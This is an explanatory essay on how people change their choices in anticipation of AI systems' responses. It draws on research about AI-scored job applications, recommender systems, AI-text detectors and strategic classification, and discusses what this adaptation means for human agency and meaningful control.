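# How people adapt their choices to an AI's anticipated responses, and what this does to human agency and oversight

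## What does it mean to adapt to an AI's anticipated response?

Anticipatory adaptation occurs when a person changes her choice because of how she expects an artificial intelligence (AI) system to respond. Job applicants do it when they know that software will score them. Writers do it when they drop a word they expect a content filter to block, and an official may do it when a machine can overturn his decision. Economists, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers all study parts of this, mostly under different names. All the parts raise the question of how much control a person keeps over a decision she has shaped around a machine's expected response.

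Suppose a woman applies for a job in an insurance company's complaints department. The company emails her five questions to answer on video. Software will score the recordings, and the company will invite the highest scorers to meet a manager. For a question about a difficult day at work, she had planned to describe how she was able to calm a furious customer because she sensed that he was frightened. But she guesses, as many applicants in experiments do, that a computer will look for structure and figures and give no credit for intuition. So before recording, she replaces that story with one about a spreadsheet she used to cut a backlog of complaints by a quarter.

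Up to that moment, the software has done nothing. She acted on an anticipated response, meaning what she believed the system would do. That expectation rested on a lay belief, an untested everyday assumption about what such a system values or how it works. Both may be wrong. Her recording would have been the same if the company had announced the software but never installed it.

Some invented numbers show how her choice depends on what she believes about the software. Suppose an invitation is worth 100 to her, and telling the customer story, which she thinks is truest of herself, is worth another 20 whether or not she is invited. She believes the customer story has a 40% chance of earning an invitation and the spreadsheet story a 65% chance. The customer story is then worth 0.40 × 100 + 20 = 60 and the spreadsheet story 65, so she switches to the spreadsheet story. But suppose the software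 actually treats the two stories alike and gives either a 50% chance. The customer story was then worth 70 and the spreadsheet story 50. Her mistaken guess leaves her 20 worse off and gives the company a less accurate picture of her.

Adapting to an AI's anticipated response differs from taking a machine's advice, though the two are easy to confuse. If a coaching program had told the applicant to mention the spreadsheet, she would have read its output and accepted it. Persuasion also starts from an output, but it changes what she thinks about the matter itself, as when a chatbot convinces her that she is more analytical than intuitive. When she adapts, she may still believe that the frightened customer makes the better story. She would have delegated the choice if she had let a program write her answers, but she chose every word herself.

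Anticipation has to be studied differently from advice. A researcher who studies advice can record what people decide, show them the machine's output, and record what they decide next. With anticipation, the researcher has no output to show between the two measurements and has to vary what people expect instead. Reacting and anticipating are also hard to separate in practice once someone meets the same system repeatedly. If the company rejects our applicant and she changes her answers for the next recording, she is reacting to an old response and anticipating a new one.

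### Influence without a command

The general pattern does not depend on computers. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described it in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions, and *Man and His Government* (Friedrich, 1963) devotes a chapter to influence and the rule. His best illustration concerns Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. Someone asked Crowe in private how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the office to change course. His answer seems to imply that the public hardly mattered.

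Friedrich thought Crowe had counted the wrong thing. Almost every day, Crowe's colleagues discussed how the public or Parliament would react to a move, and they avoided whatever looked likely to cause trouble. Because they usually guessed right, they rarely had to reverse a decision. Friedrich's rule implies that if an observer finds that a group has forced even one reversal, that group probably influences decisions throughout the setting, including the many that nobody reversed.

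Friedrich offered the rule as a hypothesis, but it is hard to test because a long run of decisions without a reversal fits both a group whose wishes everyone anticipates perfectly and a group everyone ignores. A visible reversal is some evidence for anticipation, since it proves that the group can get decisions reversed, but it doesn't show how many of the other decisions would have gone differently if nobody had anticipated the group's reaction. The same difficulty arises with a machine that can overrule people. If it seldom does so, people may be making good decisions independently, or they may have learned to make decisions it won't overrule.

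Correct anticipation can also do harm. Friedrich's other example is Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary, who hesitated to make Britain's position clear before the First World War. Grey believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced it would fight beside France and Russia. Friedrich accepted that Grey had probably judged public opinion correctly, but still regarded the hesitation as fatal.

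Later sociologists tried to turn the rule into a theory of how expectations produce power. In *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, Samuel and Zelditch (1986) define power as control over rewards and penalties that lets one actor get compliance from another who would otherwise be unwilling. On their reading of Friedrich, how often the weaker party complies depends on what she expects the stronger party to do with that control, rather than on what the stronger party does. They note that the political scientist Jack Nagel had explained the rule with subjective expected utility, the calculation made above for the applicant. The chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability she gives it, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total.

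Samuel and Zelditch thought this calculation left too much out, because people also form expectations about each other's expectations. They suspected that as these expectations settle, power becomes stable, the same resources produce more compliance, and open demands, threats and punishments become rarer. They say these are intuitions from their own observation and that others may disagree. Still, if open uses of power do become rarer in this way, that is a reason to distrust any measure of a machine's influence that counts only its interventions.

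Anticipatory obedience, a darker relative of the rule, means conforming in advance to what an authority seems to want, often without any order. The standard example is Austria in early 1938, when local people, without explicit orders, began forcing Jews to scrub the symbols of independent Austria from the streets as Hitler prepared to annex the country. In Germany, according to the historian of science Ute Deichmann, many scientists and university administrators pushed out Jewish colleagues before any decree required it. The historian Timothy Snyder writes that "a citizen who adapts in this way is teaching power what it can do."

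The comparison with an applicant and her spreadsheet is limited because anticipatory obedience implies an authority whom people fear or want to please, while someone who adapts to a scoring program may be trying to game it. The phrase also carries a moral judgment that "anticipatory adaptation" does not. But Snyder's point about teaching still applies in one respect, since many AI systems learn from records of what people do, and those records include behavior people had already adjusted to the system.

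### Expecting what the other expects

So far, only one side has been anticipating the other's response. In ordinary social life both sides do, and sociologists call this double contingency. The term comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, and *The Communication of Meaning in Anticipatory Systems* (Leydesdorff, 2008) quotes his 1951 formulation at length. According to Parsons, a person expects each option open to her to pose a different problem for the other person, who will respond from a range of options of his own. Her expectations therefore go beyond being treated a certain way because of who she is.

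The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built a theory of society on this idea. *Expectation-driven interaction* (Barber, Blanchard and colleagues, 2006) explains his version with two business partners who meet in the morning. Each expects the other to say "good morning", and the greeting goes smoothly. If they quarrelled last time, each is less sure that the other will reply. Neither can know what the other is thinking, so each has to work out what the other expects of him, which Luhmann calls an expectation of an expectation. Fixed roles, such as customer or judge, make this easier because they give people something stable to base their guesses on.

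Leydesdorff tries to put this into an equation,

x(t) = a · x(t+1) · (1 − x(t+1)),

where x(t) is one person's present state, x(t+1) is the state that she expects to be in next, 1 − x(t+1) is the state that she expects of the other person, and a is a parameter. The equation runs backwards compared with most models of change, since the expected future determines the present. The other person enters it only as she imagines him. Solving for the future state gives

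x(t+1) = ½ ± ½ √(1 − 4x(t)/a).

The plus-or-minus sign means that, when a is 4 or more, there are generally two possible next states at each step and up to 2^N after N steps. Expectations about expectations therefore multiply the possible futures, and someone has to decide between them. Leydesdorff simulated the equation with random decisions and did not fit it to anyone's behaviour, so it is better read as a precise analogy than as evidence. Like the job interview, it illustrates that a person can have a complete picture of the other party to guide their actions before the two have interacted.

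### When the other party is a machine

People can adapt to several kinds of AI system. A classifier sorts cases into categories or scores them, using patterns learned from earlier cases; the interview software is one. A recommender system chooses which videos, products or vacancies to show someone by predicting what she will watch, buy or click on. She may avoid clicking on a video because she does not want twenty more like it. A language model, the core of a chatbot, is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text. People may reword a question to a chatbot because they expect it to refuse the original wording.

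The most obvious difference between an AI and a human judge is scale. A recruiter who dislikes career changers affects the people who apply to her. If hundreds of employers buy the same classifier, a belief about what it penalizes can change applications across an industry, even if the belief is false.

Uniform treatment compounds this. Among human recruiters one applicant's dull answer is another's refreshing candour, so it can pay to be oneself and keep trying. A single model in many places removes much of that variety. It may also remove favouritism, and an applicant who has met with prejudice from people could reasonably prefer it. But if everyone faces the same judge, and everyone has heard the same rumours about it, their answers are likely to converge. (The uniformity is only approximate for language models, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions.)

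People are opaque too, and Luhmann's theory begins with black boxes facing each other. But in Barber and colleagues' account, people who communicate also assume that they share a world of meaning, in which a remark counts as roughly the same thing for both. An applicant who tells a human manager about the frightened customer can imagine how the story will sound, because she knows how it would sound to her. This reasoning may fail completely with a classifier.

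An applicant who never sees her score has few other ways to learn what loses points. Samuel and Zelditch list four sources of expectations about power: direct experience, reports from third parties, generalisation from similar people, and the traditions in which a person grows up. She gets little from direct experience, so she has to rely on hearsay, whatever she already believes about computers, and the general culture. Her ignorance may well give the company more power over her, since someone who cannot tell what loses points has to guard against everything that might.

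Double contingency seems to survive only in a reduced form when one party is a machine. A classifier with a fixed rule has no expectations of the applicant in Luhmann's sense and will not detect that she is adapting to it. Mutual guessing returns through the people around the system, for instance when a designer expects applicants to rehearse and changes the scoring. It also returns when the company retrains the model on recordings that applicants made with the previous version in mind.

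### The worry in four links

Agency is the capacity to choose and act for one's own reasons. The applicant wanted the job and chose the story she thought would get it, so she seems to have had some agency. Whether she had less than before depends on which theory of autonomy or domination one accepts.

People have meaningful human control over a system when its conduct responds to human reasons and can be traced to people who understand it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea its best-known analysis in 2018, during a debate about autonomous weapons. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The insurance company's system fails this condition if the company wants patient staff and the score mostly reflects how fast applicants speak.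 Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. This condition isn't met if nobody at the company or its supplier knows what the score measures.

A manager who uses hiring software can be in the same position as the applicant. She has the final say over whom to hire, and the software only flags choices it rates as poor. After a few months, she may stop proposing candidates she expects it to flag. She still signs every decision and the log contains no disagreements, so she appears to be in full control, but the software's ratings may be determining who gets hired. The general worry is that a person can remain formally in charge while deciding less. This worry consists of four claims, each of which can be tested.

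1. **People model the AI.** They form beliefs about what the system rewards, predicts or refuses. Researchers can ask them, and check whether the answers differ from what the same people believe about a human judge.
2. **They change their choices.** An experimenter can tell some people that an AI will assess them and others that a person will, assign the two messages by chance, and compare what people do.
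3. **The change becomes habitual.** The word for this is internalisation, meaning adaptation that persists when the system is absent or no longer matters to the outcome. The test is to take the system away and keep watching.
4. **The machine thereby settles what people formally decide.** Here an experimenter would hold the case fixed and alter only what the decision-maker expects of the machine. If the decision moves with the expectation, the machine has a share in it, even where it never intervened.

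The steps in this chain depend on each other less than the numbering suggests. The software can steer the manager without her forming a habit, as long as she works out each time what it will flag. A decision that changes with an expectation also does not prove that anyone has lost control. Grey adjusted to his public, and ministers in a democracy are meant to do that to some extent. If the manager drops a candidate because the prospect of a flag made her look again and she found a real weakness, the software has helped her decide well by her own standards. There is much more reason to worry if she drops the candidate but still thinks they were the right one.

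## How do people guess what an AI wants, and what do they change?

People who know only that "an AI" will assess them tend to assume that it rewards analysis and gives little credit for intuition or feeling, so they describe themselves as more analytical. The applicant who talked about a spreadsheet instead of her frightened customer did this. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, call this change in self-description the AI assessment effect and report twelve studies of it, with 13,342 participants.

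In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and told the rest that a person would. They didn't say what the task was, since a maths problem or a poem would have hinted at the right approach. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they would rely on logic and how far on what felt good. Those who expected an AI said they would rely more on logic (an average of 6.00, against 5.59 for those who expected a person) and less on what felt good (4.20 against 4.82).

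The groups differed much more in what they believed about their assessor. Belief that the assessor put analytical attributes ahead of intuitive ones averaged 5.79 in the AI group and 4.19 in the human group. The researchers estimated that this belief accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in analytical self-description, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. The result is only suggestive because they measured the belief in this study but didn't manipulate it.

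People also change how they describe themselves for human assessors. Another of the studies included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed, and they averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. Those expecting a person averaged 5.60 and those expecting an AI 5.85, so the shift from the unassessed average was more than twice as large for the AI. In exploratory measures, people facing the AI also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less attentive to ethical and social considerations. An insurance company that wants patient, considerate complaints staff would not want applicants to hide those qualities.

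Familiarity with AI didn't seem to reduce the effect. Goergen and colleagues tested 1,166 Americans from a nationally representative sample and found no reliable difference by AI literacy, attitude to AI or daily use of it. Age was the only trait with a statistically significant influence, with younger people showing a stronger effect.

Studies deserve more weight when participants' descriptions of themselves have consequences. In one such study, 1,789 online workers competed for places in a real research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 for someone who puts them all on top and 18 for someone with no overall leaning. Workers presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an algorithm to judge the ranking (a median of 16) than when they expected a person to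 (a median of 18). The shift was real but small, with a correlation of 0.11 between type of assessor and ranking.

The researchers also advertised two event-planner jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, that differed only in whether an AI or a recruiter would assess the applications. Among 278 applicants, those writing for the AI rated themselves as more analytical (4.41 on a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical) than those writing for a recruiter (4.02). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not properly randomise on the platform and alternated batches of invitations instead, and because the form told applicants to "convince" the assessor.

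People may suspect that an AI is assessing them even when nobody has told them so. Equalture, a company that assesses job candidates through games, had not told its candidates whether a person or an algorithm would judge them. When Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 of them, the average answer leaned towards an algorithm, at 4.69 on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm). Candidates who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12 and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that a company can unintentionally lead candidates to change how they behave.

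The shift could also change who gets the job. Participants in one study described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and many of them had a different assessor the second time. The researchers then simulated an employer who accepts anyone scoring above 6 on the analytical scale, and calculated that 27% of participants would pass only if an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns, but the simulation used a single trait and a hypothetical employer. Some of the 27% is probably random variation too, because people seldom answer a questionnaire identically twice.

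### Working for a machine

Expecting an AI judge also changes the work people hand in. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 American online workers to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told 105 workers that ChatGPT would judge their captions and 103 that a human graduate would, and neither group knew about the other. They told both groups that the judge would look for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar.

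Workers writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than the human group (an average of 251 characters versus 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds versus 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the human group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that someone used an outside tool, but a worker can also consult a chatbot and type out the answer. The researchers offered workers a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-generated, and 13 who had never pasted anything predicted that it would.

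The raw scores don't show clearly whether the captions got worse. Both ChatGPT and three human graders scored every caption out of 9, regardless of which judge the worker had expected. ChatGPT gave higher marks to the captions written for a human, 6.32 against 6.05. The human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT, 5.07 against 4.97, apparently because they liked long captions and pasted ones. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, the ChatGPT group's were worse on every measure, by between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation.

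That adjustment needs care because announcing the judge changed how long the captions were. Comparing captions of equal length may therefore mean comparing different kinds of worker. An employer who wants a good caption and doesn't mind a long one could look at the raw human grades and see a tiny improvement.

Almog and colleagues suspect that workers kept captions short for a human judge because they assumed people prefer concise, polished writing. If so, the workers misjudged people, since an extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the human graders and only half a point more from ChatGPT. When people write differently for an AI than for a human, the difference can therefore come from a mistaken belief about either one.

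But the researchers didn't ask workers what they thought ChatGPT would like, so a guess about its preferences may not be the main cause. Perhaps people care less about impressing a program. Workers with a human judge said they felt happier about a high score, regardless of the money, than workers judged by ChatGPT did (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). The payment scheme does rule out the explanation that workers slacked because they expected ChatGPT to mark leniently, since they competed only against others with the same judge.

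### Teaching the recommender

An applicant or a caption writer wants a good score from one assessment. Someone using a recommender system has a longer game to play, because what she does with today's song may affect which songs she hears tomorrow. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, set this out as a model. At each step t the platform recommends an item Zₜ, the user responds with a behaviour Bₜ (listening to the end, say, or pressing "like"), and she gets a payoff U(Zₜ, Bₜ). A naive user picks whatever is best right now:

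Bₜ = the B that maximises U(Zₜ, B).

A forward-looking user instead picks a policy π, meaning a rule for how to respond to each item, that maximises her expected total over all T steps:

π = the policy that maximises E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)].

The two differ because the forward-looking user expects her current behaviour to change later items. She predicts how using A, the algorithm she believes the platform uses, whether or not the platform actually uses it.

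Cen and colleagues illustrate this with a cat video. Suppose, using invented numbers, that watching it is worth 5 to a user and skipping it is worth 0. She believes watching will bring her three more cat videos, worth 2 each because she'll tire of them, while skipping will bring three varied videos worth 4 each. Watching is then worth 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 in total, and skipping is worth 0 + 3 × 4 = 12. She therefore skips a video she would have enjoyed, and if the platform treats her as a naive user, it records that she doesn't like cat videos.

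Under the model, a naive user will behave the same whatever she believes about the algorithm and however long she expects to use it, while a forward-looking user may change her behaviour in response to either. To test for both effects, the researchers built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after dropping those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Everyone listened to songs in two five-minute sessions.

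The incentive condition varied whether participants had reason to think about future recommendations. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. The information condition varied what participants believed about the algorithm. Just before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and gave a third no such information. Only the instructions differed between groups. The songs came at random from the same pool, and nothing participants did during the sessions affected what they heard next.

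The wording affected how often people used the "like" and "dislike" buttons. Participants who thought these counted most pressed them 1.9 times as often as those who thought listening time counted most, according to the paper's abstract (the averages in the body, 11.7 and 6.4, give a ratio closer to 1.8). Separately, the promise of personal recommendations led people to press the buttons 3.6 more times, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

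Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that participants were just trying to please the researchers, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. If a researcher mentions that an algorithm counts likes, for example, a cooperative participant will press "like" whether or not he cares about future songs. First, the promise of recommendations changed behaviour even among people who were told nothing about the algorithm, although the promise gave no clue about which behaviour was tracked and each participant saw only one version of it. Second, the group told about listening time pressed "like" or "dislike" 3.0 fewer times than the group told nothing, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. Third, the promise of recommendations affected age groups differently, with people under 35 relying much more on fast skips, and it is hard to see why a wish to please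 would take a different form at different ages.

The second reply is the most persuasive, because cutting back on likes makes sense only to someone with a theory of how the algorithm works. But the replies don't fully answer the objection. In the model, what the algorithm tracks matters only because it affects later recommendations, so the information should have made more difference to people who expected recommendations than to people who didn't. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. They acknowledge elsewhere that people who plan ahead on Spotify may keep doing so out of habit when nothing depends on it, which could explain the result. So could politeness towards the experimenters, or a sample too small to reveal the difference.

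### Hiding from the recommender

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described clearly doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. These shares are rough because the question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall some, and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten runs that disagreed considerably.

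One respondent gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song he hated in order to get more punk. Another tries to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube, and a third gets nervous when a friend with different taste searches on her phone. Several people hold back clicks and searches because of what a system might infer from them. One, who expected related advertisements to follow, wrote, "I avoid searching something embarrassing unless it is in incognito mode."

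Someone who decides not to search, unlike someone who switches to incognito mode, doesn't find out what she wanted to know. Logs don't record searches that people avoid, so this influence is as easy to overlook as the public's influence was for Crowe. The same expectation could stop someone from asking a chatbot about a debt or a symptom. But the listeners' answers are anecdotes about searches, clicks and advertisements, so they are little help in estimating how often people withhold prompts, or even how often they avoid searches.

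### Writing for the detector

AI detectors estimate how likely it is that a program wrote a text. Schools and universities use them to catch cheating, and students who have not cheated have begun to write with them in mind. A parent writing for Techdirt (2026) reported that a checker had scored their child's school essay as "18% AI written". The child spent an afternoon removing words and testing sentences one at a time, and replacing "devoid" with "without" brought the score down to 0%. The child concluded that it was safer to use simple words and not to sound too good. The child removed "devoid" in reaction to a score, but would be anticipating the detector by writing the next essay more plainly from the start.

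Other students adapt without having been accused. Das (2026), a second-year student at a New York high school, wrote that he had "dumbed down" a paper for fear of a false allegation. To Vima quoted a student in Boston who says he never uses AI for essays but runs every one through a detector before handing it in. Jacobs reports in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* that some students even use generative AI to keep their work from being flagged. Sellers now offer to check students' detector scores for them, as Moorhouse and Jia (2026) describe in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*. Some editors also screen submissions with detectors, and Johnston (2026) reported in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that writers fear losing work over a false result.

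Students' fear of AI detectors is easier to document than the change in their writing. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found that students on Reddit discussed detectors more than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%), and often worried about false accusations that hadn't happened yet. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reported on a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed about being wrongly flagged. A company that sells student support commissioned the poll.

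Researchers at the University of Warwick studied 4,820 student reports from a ten-year period and found that the language has become more formal and sophisticated since 2022. This counts against the idea that simplification is the main trend in student writing. It doesn't refute the accounts of students who say they simplify their prose, because the spread of chatbots could easily hide a minority who are writing more plainly.

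*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gave writers a chatbot and warned a random group that software would scan their work for AI. Both groups relied on the chatbot almost completely, with average overlap scores of 0.953 for those who were warned and 0.978 for those who weren't. This suggests that a warning does little to stop people using a chatbot they have been given. It is the nearest randomised experiment to a test of how a warning affects people who write every word themselves, but it can't settle that question.

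Students who avoid long words so that AI detectors won't flag their work may be partly right about the software. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined 642 published abstracts and found that, outside science and engineering, those with long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores. But detectors differ widely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing. The share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors, and the same edits raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. A student who polishes or roughens her style to avoid being flagged may therefore raise her score on the detector her university uses.

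Human readers are no more consistent. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from students in Vermont with 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged text as AI-generated. The students took neutrality and a lack of emotion as signs of AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and a promotional tone. So if a student removes emotion from an essay to get past the software, her classmates may think AI wrote it.

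### Correcting the belief

If a false belief causes the change, correcting the belief should undo it. Goergen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with the attribute-ranking task, where a lower number means a higher ranking for analytical attributes. In the first, with 2,321 participants, some of those facing an algorithm had to write down reasons why their expectations about it might be wrong. They then ranked analytical attributes no higher than people facing a human did (both groups had a median of 20, against 18 for those who faced the algorithm without the exercise). In the second, with 2,370 participants, the researchers told some people that it was "a misjudgment" to think an algorithm could not process emotion and intuition, and asked them for a reason why it might focus on these as well. These participants overcorrected, presenting themselves as less analytical than people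 facing a human did (a median of 21 against 20, with 19 for the other algorithm group).

These experiments are the best evidence that the belief causes the effect, because the researchers changed the belief directly, but they have two weaknesses. First, many people quit when they reached the writing exercise. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to do it, compared with fewer than 30 from each of the other groups, so those who stayed may have been unusually compliant. Second, participants could guess fairly easily what the experimenter wanted to see from a message that called one belief a misjudgment. Cen and colleagues had to answer the same objection.

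Some employers tell candidates that an AI does the early screening but a human makes the final decision. Goergen and colleagues tested this arrangement with 2,330 people and found that it reduced the AI's effect without removing it. The median was 19, compared with 18 for people facing only an AI and 20 for people facing only a human. The effect may persist because candidates have to get past the AI before a human sees them.

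The natural remedy for guessing is to tell people more, but whether it works depends on what they are told. Laws in Illinois and New York City already require employers to be open about their use of AI in assessment. Candidates who are told only that an AI is involved may start guessing what it wants, as Goergen and colleagues observed. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) recommends that managers practice "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. This would be fairer to candidates because they would know what is being assessed, but some will then aim for a high score without having the quality it is meant to measure. Employers would also need to know what their software rewards. The second experiment on beliefs was less demanding because it only replaced one untested belief about an algorithm with another.

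The same article recommends regular audits to check whether candidates are all starting to look alike. Such an audit needs a comparison, such as answers from people who thought a human would be watching. An insurance company that receives hundreds of stories about spreadsheets can't tell from the recordings alone whether its applicants are unusually analytical or have all heard that AI favors analytical answers.

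## When does it pay to adapt to an automated decision rule, and who bears the cost?

If the insurance company published what its interview software rewards, applicants could work out whether changing was worth the cost. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who know the rule and can change their features at a cost. A feature is anything about a person that the rule uses, such as how many loans she has or how she words an application. Adapting is worthwhile when she values approval more than the change costs her. Much of the research is about how designers should respond to such changes, and what costs their countermeasures impose on everyone else.

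Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer modelled the problem in 2011 as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the version that later researchers mostly build on. In its example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils by counting books, parents can buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances.

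In the game, the designer publishes a rule f. A person with features x then chooses the features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is the value of the decision to her and c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so a person will spend up to 2 to turn one into the other. The designer wants to be right about the features people started with, because unread books don't make a child a better pupil.

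### A loan with a published cut-off

Suppose a lender approves loans by score and wants to approve people whose true score, before any adapting, is 60 or more. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant and refusal 0. Raising a score costs 0.1 a point, and people will do it even if they only break even. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more will meet it, since raising a score by 10 points costs exactly what approval is worth. The lender therefore moves the cut-off to 70. Someone at 60 will still raise their score enough to meet it, but someone at 59 won't, because that would cost 1.1, so the lender again approves exactly the people it wants to.

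Qualified applicants bear the cost, and their spending doesn't make them more likely to repay. An applicant with a true score of 65 must spend 0.5 to get the loan she already deserved, and one with a true score of 60 must spend as much as the loan is worth to him.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to win approval the social burden:

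social burden = E[lowest cost of reaching approval | qualified].

If qualified applicants are spread evenly from 60 to 80, half of them start below a cut-off of 70 and need to spend 0.5 on average, so the burden is 0.25. At a cut-off of 65, a quarter of them need to spend 0.25 on average, so the burden is about 0.06. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, raising the cut-off to counter gaming always increases the burden if it improves accuracy.

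They conclude that designers should often settle for less accuracy. A university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and barely improves its choices. An aid agency deciding whom to help after a disaster has even more reason to be lenient, because the people who most need help may be least able to change the features it uses to decide.

### When some people pay more per point

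Now add a second group of applicants, for whom each point costs 0.2. They will climb at most 5 points. The lender can't set a separate cut-off for each group, so every choice leads to mistakes:

| Published cut-off | Low-cost group gets approval from | High-cost group gets approval from | Lender's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 55 | Approves unqualified people in both groups |
| 65 | 55 | 60 | Approves low-cost applicants from 55 up to 60 |
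| 67 | 57 | 62 | Approves low-cost applicants from 57 up to 60; refuses high-cost applicants from 60 up to 62 |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Refuses high-cost applicants from 60 up to 65 |

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that this pattern is general. A lender that cares only about avoiding mistakes will choose a cut-off from 65 to 70. Within that range, it can wrongly approve only applicants who find it easier to raise their scores and wrongly refuse only those who find it harder, so its errors always favour the people who were already better off.

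The lender may have no reason of its own to prefer either end of the range. If the groups are equally large, true scores are evenly spread and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, raising the cut-off by a point prevents as many wrongful approvals as it causes wrongful refusals. Accuracy is then the same at 65 and at 70, and the choice only determines which group benefits from the errors. This tie depends on a constant cost per point. Hu and colleagues found that the strict end is more accurate when each further point costs more than the last, and the lenient end is more accurate when each costs less.

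Cost here includes time, information and how hard a given sum is to afford. Two applicants may pay the same fee for a course that raises their scores, but the poorer one gives up more to pay it. In the example above, if the scores of both groups' qualified members are spread evenly from 60 to 80, the high-cost group's social burden is twice the other group's. Raising the cut-off from 65 to 70 widens the gap between the two burdens from about 0.06 to 0.25.

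Milli and colleagues showed that a gap can also open when a score is equally hard for everyone to raise by one point. In 301,536 American credit scores, they found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If a lender raised its cut-off, black borrowers who would repay would therefore have to raise their scores by more, on average, than white borrowers who would repay. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard they are to raise, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

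Subsidising a disadvantaged group's higher costs of adapting can leave that group worse off. Hu and colleagues constructed a case, with scores from 0 to 1, in which the designer's best cut-off without a subsidy was 0.398. When it could subsidise the high-cost group, its best plan was to pay about 44% of their costs and raise the cut-off to 0.546. Some qualified members of that group then missed out, and those who still adapted paid more than before despite the subsidy. The low-cost group was also worse off, and only the designer gained. A designer can avoid this by promising not to raise the cut-off when it introduces the subsidy.

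### Gaming and improvement

The loan example assumes that applicants only game their scores, raising them without becoming safer borrowers. Opening an extra credit line to lift a score is gaming, but paying off debts may be a real improvement that makes someone a safer borrower. A lender might welcome that kind of adaptation, and the burden of a strict cut-off would be easier to defend.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a rule can encourage useful effort. They imagine a teacher who sees only a student's test mark and homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, cheating earns the student more points than studying. But if the teacher adds the two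 marks, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so the student studies.

What matters is how cheaply the student can replace studying. To match an hour of it, she needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 80 minutes in all. In general, some weighting of the marks will get her to spend all her time studying if

(study's gain on the test ÷ cheating's gain on the test) + (study's gain on homework ÷ copying's gain on homework) ≥ 1.

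If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the sum would be 2/3. She could get the same marks from 40 minutes of cheating and copying, with 20 minutes to spare, so no weighting would get her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that more complicated grading schemes wouldn't help either, as long as they never penalise a higher mark. If any such scheme can induce the effort the teacher wants, a weighted sum can too.

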